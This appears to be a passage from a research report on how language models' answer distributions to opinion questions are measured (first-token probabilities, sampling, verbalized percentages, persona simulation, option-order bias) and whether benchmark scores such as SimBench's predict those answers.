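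If every reply is a single letter, sampling at temperature 1 only gives a noisy estimate of the first-token distribution. For an option with a true share of 5%, the standard error after 100 replies is about 2 percentage points. Sampling is more useful when replies are longer, because it picks up refusals and answers that come after an opening phrase. It also works when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities.

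With many possible answers, however, the number of replies needed rises quickly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) covers choices among 300 airports, where estimating the rarer choices reliably would take thousands of replies per distribution. In its test with Llama-3.3-70B, the sampled destinations clustered on very few airports at both temperatures tried, while the percentages the model wrote were spread much more widely.

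Even with only two options, post-trained models can fail to vary their answers when told to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. However, when they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%.

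Raising the temperature does not help much here. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the logarithms of the two options' probabilities, which was 14.75. At temperature 1, that means odds of about 2.5 million to one. Dividing the gap by the temperature gives the new one, so a 70/30 split would require

$$T = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17 .$$

OpenAI's service allows a temperature of at most 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,600 to one. Without any instruction about percentages, the gap was only 6.50, so asking for a 70/30 split made the answers even less varied.

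Different prompts didn't solve the problem either. Jang and colleagues told the model about its past answers, showed it 20 example draws, and walked it through picking a random number and converting it into an option. Averaged over five target distributions, the total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 with these and other corrections, compared with 0.52 with the plain instruction. The random-number step has the same weakness, since GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

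Descriptions of the same five distributions were off by only 0.03, but the prompt had already stated the percentages, so a model could simply copy them. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o could not sample from a known distribution. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model knew anything about public opinion. Testing that requires survey questions.

### Free text sorted by a judge

Users rarely give a chatbot lettered options, so free-text answers are closer to ordinary use. The researcher asks the question without options, collects many replies, and has a judge, usually another language model, match each reply to an option. The counts form the distribution. The tested model never sees the list of options, so its answers can't reflect a preference for a particular letter or position.

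When a model answers in its own words, the measured distribution depends on how its replies are sorted into the answer options. Wang and colleagues compared several sorting methods in *My Answer is C*. Searching for the option letter sorted 55% of replies correctly, and an open-weight model given no examples sorted 35% correctly. The same model reached 99% after training on 1,000 labeled replies. Some replies are hard for anyone to sort. When asked how other countries saw the United States after Joe Biden became president, one model chose both "a little more positively" and "a lot more positively". Another was asked whether being an evangelical Christian helps people get ahead, and it discussed the question without choosing an option.

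*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against one member of the research team on 200 replies. The two agreed on 74% of all replies and on 81% of those both considered usable. Errors at this level can change the shape of a distribution. Suppose 90 of 100 replies favor democracy, 10 favor the economy, and the judge misclassifies a tenth of each group. It will count 81 + 1 = 82 for democracy and 18 for the economy, so the distribution will look wider than it is.

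Changing the answer format can reverse the ranking of models by how closely they match human answers, even when the questions stay the same. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used 158 OpinionQA questions related to gender. Of three open-weight models, Mistral-7B came closest to the human answers with multiple choice and free text but was furthest from them when it rated its agreement with each option. Gemma-12B showed the reverse. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since the researchers averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages into a distribution.

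Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) left free-text answers out of their comparison in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* because models refuse many controversial questions, it is unclear exactly how users would phrase them, and automatic grading is costly and has its own biases.

### What happens to refusals

A first-token distribution records refusals only if "Refused" is one of the options, and even then it misses those written as full sentences. Wang and colleagues counted both kinds of refusal in the written replies and found that Llama-2-7b chat declined up to 51.4% of the OpinionQA questions. Its first-token probabilities would still give an opinion on every question, including those it declined to answer.

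Dropping refusals can make very different models look the same. Suppose that in 100 responses, one model picks democracy 45 times, picks the economy 5 times and refuses 50 times. Without the refusals, its distribution is 90/10, the same as that of a model that always answers and splits 90/10. If refusals count as a separate outcome, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

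Studies differ in how they handle this:

- Grief-Albert and colleagues drop refusals from the human data as well as any reply that the judge cannot use. For their base models, the judge could use between 79% and 87% of replies on average.
- *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* puts refusals and off-topic replies into one "Refused" category, which therefore also contains answers that the judge could not place.
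- Ahnert and colleagues count invalid answers as wrong when they score predictions about individual people.

Missing answers also affect verbalized percentages. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct returned a distribution for only 82 of 100 questions, so its average covers fewer questions than the other models' averages.

### Verbalized percentages

To get verbalized percentages, researchers name a population and ask the model to write, in a fixed format that software can read, what share of that population would choose each option. One reply gives the whole distribution. However, the model is predicting other people's answers, so its own answer may not be the option with the highest percentage.

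The stated percentages tend to be too even. In Liu and colleagues' World Values Survey comparison, the average normalized entropy was 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages and 0.766 for the human answers.

Models may also round the percentages they give. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave their confidence in an answer mostly as multiples of 5. If they round opinion shares the same way, an opinion held by 2% of people would appear as 0% or 5%.

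Meister and colleagues compared verbalized percentages, first-token probabilities, and a format in which the model wrote a string of 30 letters, one for each simulated respondent. They used political questions, questions on global issues, and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's answer distribution and that of the group it was asked to imitate.

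| | First-token probabilities | String of 30 letters | Verbalized percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Llama and GPT-4 both did worse than a uniform guess when measured by first-token probabilities, and Llama was closer to the human answers than GPT-4. With the other two formats, both models beat the uniform guess, and GPT-4 was closer to the human answers. The string of letters has an inherent disadvantage, because even 30 draws from the correct distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

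Meister and colleagues call the difference between the string and the percentages a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". For Llama, the string's error was about a third larger than the percentages' error. The percentages were still far from perfect. On the political and book questions, Llama's verbalized percentages had an average error of 0.225, only slightly lower than the 0.250 of crowd workers who guessed other people's answers, and people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party.

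### Describing public opinion instead of simulating respondents

Many researchers build a distribution from simulated individuals. They describe a person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer, repeat this for many personas, and pool the answers. Jang and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions, using 100 personas with combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party taken from real Pew respondents. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Prompting GPT-4o for the population percentages directly, in one call per question, reduced the distance to 0.22.

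Lack of variation in the answers explains much of the gap. The researchers picked 20 questions and 5 personas and asked each persona every question 50 times. For 57% of the persona-question pairs, all 50 answers were the same. Many people share the same six characteristics but disagree with one another, and a persona that always gives one answer leaves out that disagreement, though a fixed answer may suit a single person.

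Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not significantly change the distance, which was 0.484. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to Pew's results than the simulated people were, at 0.339 against 0.494. The advantage of describing was therefore not limited to questions on which GPT-4o had good information.

The result also holds for two open-weight models. On the same 100 questions, stating percentages reduced the distance from 0.436 to 0.293 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.465 to 0.240 for Qwen3-8B. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two approaches for GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. One stated distribution was closer to the human answers than 20 simulated answers in 77.3%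 of cases. The simulated answers varied far too little, and the stated distributions varied slightly too much.

Some applications need an answer from every simulated person, for example when those people go on to interact. For these applications, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording and the placement of the persona between calls, which cut GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The original answers were so uniform that almost any added variety would have reduced the distance. But the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety wasn't just noise.

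Stated percentages may partly reflect survey results in the model's training data. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since their survey came out before the model's training cutoff. If nobody has surveyed a population, there is no way to check the percentages in advance.

### Combining the two kinds of distribution

Verbalized percentages have another weakness for studying the model itself, because a model can describe a public accurately and still give a different answer from the one it marked as most common. Liu and colleagues checked whether the option to which each model gave the highest percentage was also its top first-token option. On World Values Survey questions with no population named, the two matched 68.1% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B, 61.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and 56.2% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

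When the models were also asked to answer as people from particular countries, the top options from both methods were about equally close to the top human answer. The advantage of the percentages therefore came mainly from how they divided the remaining probability among the other options.

Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{first-token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{verbalized}} .$$

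The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. A fitting procedure keeps $D$ close to the verbalized distribution but adds a penalty whenever the top option in $D$ differs from the option with the highest first-token probability.

For instance, if the first-token distribution is 95/5 in favor of democracy and the verbalized one is 40/60, the mixture gives democracy a majority once $w$ exceeds 0.18. At $w = 0.2$ the mixture is 51/49. If the public splits 40/60, the verbalized distribution matches it exactly, while this mixture is off by 0.11.

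Across the study's six models and three sets of questions, mixing raised the match between top options from 71.6% to 95.6%. The match doesn't reach 100% because each model has one mixing weight for a whole set of questions. Mixing also increased the distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Liu and colleagues weigh a percentage point of matching equally with a percentage point of distance, so by their standard the gain in matching clearly outweighs the added distance. Mixing doesn't help a researcher who only wants to predict a poll.

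The mixture also doesn't predict how often the model will give each answer. In the example, the mixture is 51/49, but sampling single letters from the model at temperature 1 would produce "democracy" about 95% of the time. The mixture keeps the model's most likely answer, but its probabilities come mostly from the model's estimate of other people's answers.

### The better model depends on the method

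Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether base and post-trained models have different strengths. They used three matched pairs of open-weight models and 59 four-option questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. To produce the pooled answers, each model wrote 100 free-text replies per question, which a judge sorted. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to answer as a survey participant. To produce the percentages, each model saw the options and directly estimated the share for each one.

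The table shows the average total variation distance from Pew's results for the whole public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. Bold marks the closer model in each pair. Assigning equal shares to all options would give a distance of 0.271.

| Model pair | Pooled answers: base | Pooled answers: post-trained | Percentages: base | Percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
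| Qwen3-14B | **0.263** | 0.458 | 0.236 | **0.213** |
| Olmo-3-7B | **0.248** | 0.372 | **0.278** | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | **0.274** | 0.427 | 0.223 | **0.185** |

With pooled answers, the base model was closer to the human data in all three pairs, but with percentages, the post-trained model was closer in two pairs and practically tied in the third. Among the post-trained models, Olmo-3-7B was closest with pooled answers but furthest with percentages, where Olmo-3-32B was closest. Someone choosing between these models would therefore pick a different one depending on the method, even with the same questions and human data.

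Much of the base models' lead comes from their more varied replies. Post-trained models' replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as base models' replies did, even with the temperature raised to 1.5. Base models also ranked the differences between groups more accurately, but shrank them to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

The base models are still not good simulators. By total variation distance, they beat a uniform distribution in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21, so their errors tended to land on neighboring options. The questions cover only one subject. They date from 2019, years before the models' training data ended, so some of the distance may reflect changes in opinion.

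### What a model will say and what it knows about people

To measure the answers users will get from a model, you have to generate replies with the same instructions and temperature that users will have, and count refusals as an outcome. Free-text replies are best when users will ask open questions. Where the software offers a fixed list of options, sampling from that list is enough. First-token probabilities take less compute and can replace sampling if nearly all the probability is on the option letters and the probabilities match the answers in a sample of written replies.

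Verbalized percentages are better for estimating what a population thinks. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers to four political surveys, and verbalized percentages consistently came closest to the human distributions. Forcing the model to choose a single option worked best overall for predicting a particular person's answer. Post-trained models are usually the better choice for verbalized percentages, while base models are more promising for simulating a varied set of respondents.

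When two models with the same leaderboard average give different percentages, their estimates of public opinion differ. Comparing percentages doesn't show whether two models would give users identical or opposite answers, even if the percentages match, because a model's own top answer is often not the one it predicts most people would choose.

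## Whether benchmark scores predict answers to opinion questions

A leaderboard average is calculated without using a model's answers to opinion questions. Models with higher averages could still give answers closer to people's, because a model that has learned more from its training text may also have learned more about people.

The strongest evidence for a link between benchmark scores and answers to opinion questions comes from *SimBench*, which tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. Several are opinion polls, including OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and large surveys of Africa, Europe and Latin America. Others contain moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality tests and ratings of jokes. Models always have to predict the distribution of people's answers, even on the few questions that have a correct answer. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions covering whole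 populations, and another has 6,343 test cases covering narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

### How SimBench scores a model

With $h$ for the human distribution, $p$ for the model's and $u$ for equal shares on all options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(p,h)}{TV(u,h)}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In the earlier table of invented distributions, the uniform guess is 0.20 from the public. Model C, at 0.10, would score 50, and model F, at 0.70, would score −250. The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the denominator is zero. *SimBench* avoids this by dividing by the average distance for the whole dataset.

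Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.80. DeepSeek-R1 led the open-weight models with 34.52. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assuming equal shares for every answer. The lowest score was −21.36, for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Larger models usually scored higher. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. But Gemma 3 scored about the same with 12 billion parameters as with 27 billion.

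All these numbers are averages over very different tasks. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, where the top scores reached about 60. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on jokes, belief in conspiracies and a test of manipulativeness.

### A correlation of 0.94 from eight models

*SimBench* correlates its scores for eight of the models it tests with their published results on five other benchmarks. This report adds the intervals in the table, calculated with the standard formula for a correlation in a sample of eight.

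| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science at PhD level | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous replies | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

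The 95% interval for MMLU-Pro is calculated from the inverse hyperbolic tangent of 0.939, which is 1.73. Its standard error with $n$ models is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.447 for eight. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.85 and 2.61, which convert back to 0.69 and 0.99. The formula treats the models as a random sample, but models from the same developer are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

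The link with MMLU-Pro is therefore very likely real, but its strength is uncertain. The order of the five benchmarks is even less certain. *SimBench* attributes the high correlations to broad knowledge and the low one to the narrowness of competition mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but data from eight models aren't enough to establish it.

Suppose that the correlation really is 0.94. It still leaves room for two models with the same MMLU-Pro score to differ. If you predict a model's SimBench score from its MMLU-Pro score, the error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, here 0.34 of the standard deviation of all SimBench scores. Each of the two models has its own error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

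$$\sqrt{2(1-r^2)} = \sqrt{2(1-0.94^2)} \approx 0.48 .$$

Two models picked at random would differ by 1.41 standard deviations, so matching them on MMLU-Pro removes about two thirds of the typical difference. If $r$ is 0.69, the lower end of the interval, the matched models would differ by about 1.02 standard deviations.

The scores of all 45 models have a standard deviation of 15.6 points. If the eight models' scores vary as much, half a standard deviation is between 7 and 8 points, roughly the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 27.61.

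A correlation also depends on how different the models are. It's easy to predict that a huge model will beat a tiny one, but people usually choose between models of similar strength. If the spread of benchmark scores shrinks to a fraction $k$ of what it was and the underlying relationship stays the same, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}} .$$

The correlation of 0.94 drops to 0.48 when the spread of benchmark scores is one fifth as wide, and to 0.27 when it is one tenth as wide. Someone comparing a handful of models near the top of a leaderboard would hardly notice the relationship.

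Larger samples are available for other kinds of human judgment, and they show weaker links. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open-weight models which of two things, such as a banjo and a car, is more like a third. They used 35,000 such judgments per model, covering 128 objects, to map which objects each model treats as similar, then compared each map with one made from people's judgments. How closely a model's map matched the human one correlated at 0.74 with its score on BBH, 0.71 with MMLU, 0.68 with IFEval and only 0.36 with the puzzles in MuSR. At a correlation of 0.74, two models with equal BBH scores would typically differ by 0.95 standard deviations in how closely they match people. Similarity between objects isn't a matter of opinion in the way abortion is, so these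 figures are only a rough guide to what a larger SimBench sample would show.

### SimBench tests knowledge about people

SimBench grades post-trained models by comparing the percentages they state with the distribution of human answers. Knowing more about people should help a model match that distribution, so it is not surprising that SimBench scores rise with scores on MMLU-Pro, which also rewards broad knowledge.

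The correlation gives little evidence of how the same models would answer for themselves. When *SimBench* used first-token probabilities for the post-trained models, every model tried scored much lower, and many scored far below zero. *SimBench* uses percentages for this reason, which makes sense if the aim is to find each model's best prediction.

SimBench scores also changed little when models reasoned for longer, which tends to improve results in mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned more. The developers suggest that deliberate reasoning fits poorly with people's often intuitive answers, but whatever the cause, predicting those answers is partly a different skill from solving problems.

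### Stronger models in other studies of values and opinions

A model's rank in comparisons with human opinions can depend heavily on the measure used. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, is far more capable than its GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023. GPT-5 came first in one comparison, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the lowest. In another, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first out of 75 models and GPT-5 was near the bottom.

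*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared the percentages that eight models wrote out for 144 World Values Survey questions with the answers from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, at 0.862. Most of the other models were close behind, including the open-weight Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Aya-23-35B, an older open-weight model, scored lower. Stronger models did better, but the gap was mainly between the weakest models and the rest. Even uninformative percentages can score above 0.8 on this measure, which leaves little room for better models to score higher.

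GPT-3.5 Turbo did best in the study by Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*. They asked 75 models and 376 American adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important various qualities are in an AI system. The qualities belonged to six themes, such as ethics, performance and agency. They then subtracted each profile's own mean, so that only the differences between themes counted, and calculated

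$$F = r \times \frac{1}{1+\text{RMSE}} ,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's six ratings and the average human ratings, and RMSE is the typical difference between them in points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.575 and GPT-5 scored 0.296. Models with names that suggest a small or fast version averaged 0.411, compared with 0.334 for premium models and 0.299 for reasoning models.

The low-scoring models mostly put the themes in the right order but exaggerated the differences. In the bottom quarter, the average correlation with the human profile was 0.933, but the ratings were typically 2.22 points off, which gives a score of about 0.29. These models gave agency 1.79 and the other themes about 9, whereas people on average gave them 3.55 and about 7. An average over hundreds of people who disagree is bound to be fairly flat, and the median person scored only 0.317 against it, lower than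 56 of the 75 models. GPT-5's result is close to that of a typical respondent. The study shows that capable models don't reproduce the human average better, but not that they give inhuman answers.

Newer models also had no consistent advantage on the European Social Survey. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the answers of 50,116 people to its questions about values and opinions with those of ten commercial models, using each model's most common answer over 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest alignment, 0.745, and its predecessor Opus 4.6 scored 0.703. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.581, slightly below the older GPT-5.2 at 0.591, and DeepSeek V4 and V3 were nearly tied at 0.608 and 0.611. Mistral Large scored 0.708, and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored between 0.581 and 0.584 depending on how long it reasoned.

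These alignment scores partly reflect how extreme a model's answers are. Wightman and colleagues divide the distance between two answers by the number of options and subtract the result from 1. On a five-point question, a model that always chose the middle option would be at most two steps from anyone's answer, so it would score at least 0.6. The scores also don't measure how consistently a model answers. About 25% of DeepSeek V4's replies differed from its own most common answer, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

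Improvement with size is clearest in experiments from cognitive science. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves when several people contributed to a bad outcome. For each experiment, the researchers measured fit as $R^2$, the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. Among open-weight models, fit on text experiments correlated with model size at 0.81. After accounting for size, the researchers found that newer models were not significantly better on text.

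The best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.59 on text, while two halves of the human sample predicted each other with an $R^2$ of 0.93. To check whether poor data caused the gap, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers matched the original averages with an $R^2$ of 0.84 and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with an $R^2$ of 0.62. Progress was also much slower than in mathematics, coding and science, where the same models came close to perfect scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can train models directly on tasks where software can check the answer, which it can't do for judgments about blame or permissibility.

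The averages in this experiment come from the models' own answers, so they are evidence that capability can also bring those answers closer to human answers. But a model can match the human average without matching the spread of human answers. The models' repeated answers varied so little that the researchers asked for percentages to compare whole distributions.

### Three models tied on an answer key

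*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct example of models with equal scores but different answer distributions. Three models tied for first place with 95.6% on its 124 multiple-choice questions from an international economics contest for students. The benchmark also asks models to play economic games, to predict a person's answers to a personality survey from their age, gender and other characteristics, and to guess a person's age from their personality. It pools the predictions and measures their Wasserstein distance from the human distribution. The last row of the table shows the distance that remains from sampling noise alone. The units differ between columns, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

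| | Economics contest | Games: distance | Survey answers: distance | Age: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 26.0 | 0.86 | 8.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 31.4 | 0.90 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 21.3 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Centaur-70B | 37.7% | 16.9 | 0.43 | 5.18 |
| Human samples | – | 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The three models were almost equally good at predicting individual survey answers, with 29.6 to 30.5% correct, but their pooled answers were distributed differently. Gemini's distance was the smallest of the three in every column, and on age it was about a fifth of Claude's.

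Centaur-70B, an open-weight Llama model further trained on psychology experiments, did badly in the contest but came closer than all three to the human distributions on games and survey answers. Averaged over nine tasks, its predictions had 93% of the standard deviation of human answers, compared with 70% for Gemini and 54% for Claude Opus 4.6. One contest is a much narrower test than a leaderboard average, and games and personality surveys are not opinion polls. Still, a model can know a lot about economics without reproducing how much people's answers vary.

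### The capabilities component

Perhaps a single test measures capability poorly, and a summary of many tests would better predict answers to opinion questions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues built such a summary to find out whether benchmarks meant to measure safety really measure general capability.

They took the scores of 26 post-trained models on 12 benchmarks and rescaled them so that each benchmark had mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models, and used this sum as each model's capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the rescaled scores, and for 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

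A large first component is what you would expect when benchmarks are correlated. If each pair of $b$ benchmarks has the same correlation $\rho$, the component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1+(b-1)\rho}{b} .$$

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between their benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70%, almost exactly what they found.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They considered a correlation below 0.4 low. Two measures of how well people like a model's replies had much higher correlations, 0.787 for MT-Bench (a set of conversations graded by a language model) and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena. The researchers concluded that such tests mostly track capability. By that standard, SimBench also looks like a capability benchmark.

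Later analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79.4% for recent leading models. But the number of factors depends on the tests and the method. Kearns describes an earlier analysis that found three related abilities: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

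*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability number that predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which represents strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. This profile is common among Claude models. A developer's choices might similarly affect how its models answer opinion questions. In the European survey, Claude models took three of the top four places, but ten models are too few to separate the developer's influence from chance.

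These results don't establish that capability predicts opinions. A component summarizes only the columns in its table, and these tables contain capability tests. A column measuring agreement with a public on abortion might correlate with the first component or be unrelated to it. The procedure that Ren and colleagues applied to safety benchmarks would work just as well for testing this.

### Are models becoming more alike?

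As models get stronger, their answers could also become more alike without becoming more like people's answers. Models already give many of the same wrong answers to questions with an answer key, and there are signs that they also give similar answers to questions with no correct answer.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied models' choices between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more coherently. Coherent choices fit a single ranking, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Coherence would make a model's opinions more predictable from one question to the next, but two coherent models can still disagree, since one could rank the outcomes A, B, C and the other C, B, A.

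More direct evidence comes from open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 50 responses from each of 25 models to the same requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly produced variations on time as a river, with a smaller group on time as a weaver. To measure the overlap in general, the researchers took groups of the 50 most similar responses to a request and counted how many models they came from. The average was about 8. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, it would be 1. If the models were indistinguishable, 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25, because

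$$25\left(1-\left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{50}\right) \approx 21.8 .$$

The models therefore overlapped considerably but were still easy to tell apart on average.

Even this may overstate the similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalyzed the responses about time and found one dominant image followed by a long tail of rarer ones, instead of two groups. It also questions the original study's measure, which counted responses as converging if their similarity score was above 0.8 and compared them with responses to unrelated requests. But 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they were about the same thing. Responses reliably became more varied when the prompt asked for variety. The reanalysis leaves open whether models are converging.

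The best evidence that models agree on values comes from Lau and colleagues. In a separate experiment, they had models rank the six themes, and every model put agency last in every run. The 75 models in the later comparison also mostly agreed on the order of the themes, but they differed greatly in how far apart they rated them.

### How both findings could be true

The studies' findings are compatible if capability improves a model's knowledge of people more than it changes the model's own answers. Stronger models tended to do better when researchers asked for percentages, as in SimBench and the World Values Survey study. They had no consistent advantage when researchers asked for the models' own ratings, as in the 75-model comparison and the European survey. The cognitive experiments are a partial exception, since larger models' own answers were closer to people's. Those experiments mostly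 concern common-sense judgments, where people's average answers follow from the details of a story, whereas attitudes to religion or immigration depend less on reasoning.

As models get better at estimating public opinion, their estimates must eventually converge because they approximate the same human answers. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical SimBench scores, and their estimates were on average 0.209 and 0.211 from the human answers. By the triangle inequality, the two models' estimates could be up to 0.42 apart on average. If both errors fell to 0.05, they could be at most 0.10 apart. This reasoning doesn't apply to models' own opinions, which have no common target unless developers train for one.

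To test this explanation, researchers could put the same opinion questions to many models, collect both stated percentages and sampled answers, and calculate the distance between every pair of models under each method. If the explanation is right, the distances between stated percentages should shrink as capability rises, while those between sampled answers should shrink much less or not at all. If both shrink equally, leaderboard scores predict answers to opinion questions better than the present evidence suggests.

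Such an experiment would need many more than eight models. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between capability and closeness to human answers would require about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85. The models should include groups with nearly equal benchmark scores, because a sample ranging from tiny models to the largest ones would mostly show that tiny models do badly.

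## How option order, labels and prompt format change the answers

Two models can answer an opinion question differently because of its layout as well as its content. Swapping two options, replacing the letter labels with numbers or adding chat formatting markers doesn't change the question's meaning, but each can shift a model's answer distribution by an amount that depends on the model.

### Letter bias and position bias

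A model may tend to choose an option because of its label, such as "A" (letter bias), or because of its place in the list (position bias). In an ordinary questionnaire you can't tell these apart, since "A" always comes first. Researchers separate them by also listing the letters out of order, so that "B" sometimes comes first.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, ran this test on several families of base models and found both biases on most questions. Letter bias was more common, and small models in particular were more biased toward "A" than toward the first option. The researchers suspected this was because "A" is a frequent first word in English sentences. When they relabeled option B as "I", an even more frequent first word, the small models' bias shifted to "I". With letters that are about equally frequent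 in English, such as R, S and N, letter bias became somewhat rarer, but position bias grew substantially.

Models differ in which option letter they favor. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zheng and colleagues on a balanced set of 1,000 four-option questions. LLaMA-30B chose "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "C" most often, at 32.3%.

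These biases also affect questions with an answer key, sometimes enough to change leaderboard rankings. But a model that has learned the right answer usually gives it whichever letter labels it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that traced position bias to questions where the model is uncertain between its top options. Opinion questions have no right answer to counteract the bias, so it can affect the result more.

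Test writers can also spread the correct answers evenly over the letters, so a model that prefers "A" gains points on some questions and loses them on others. Poll scales often run in the same direction throughout, for example with "a great deal" first, so the same preference would look like consistent enthusiasm.

### How a preference for "A" can look like an opinion

A model might favor neither answer to the earlier question about democracy and the economy, yet put 80% on "A" whichever answer has that label. It would then appear to favor democracy 80 to 20 when democracy is option A, and the economy 80 to 20 when the options are swapped. Averaging over both orders gives 50/50, which correctly shows no preference.

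Most models presumably have both a preference and a letter bias. A simple way to combine them is to let $o$ be the model's odds of choosing democracy without letter bias, and $c$ the factor by which the letter "A" multiplies an option's odds. The odds of democracy are then $oc$ when it is option A and $o/c$ when it is option B. The table shows four invented models.

| Unbiased preference for democracy | Letter factor $c$ | Democracy as A | Democracy as B | Average |
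|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 4 | 86% | 27% | 56% |
| 60% | 20 | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| 95% | 4 | 99% | 83% | 91% |

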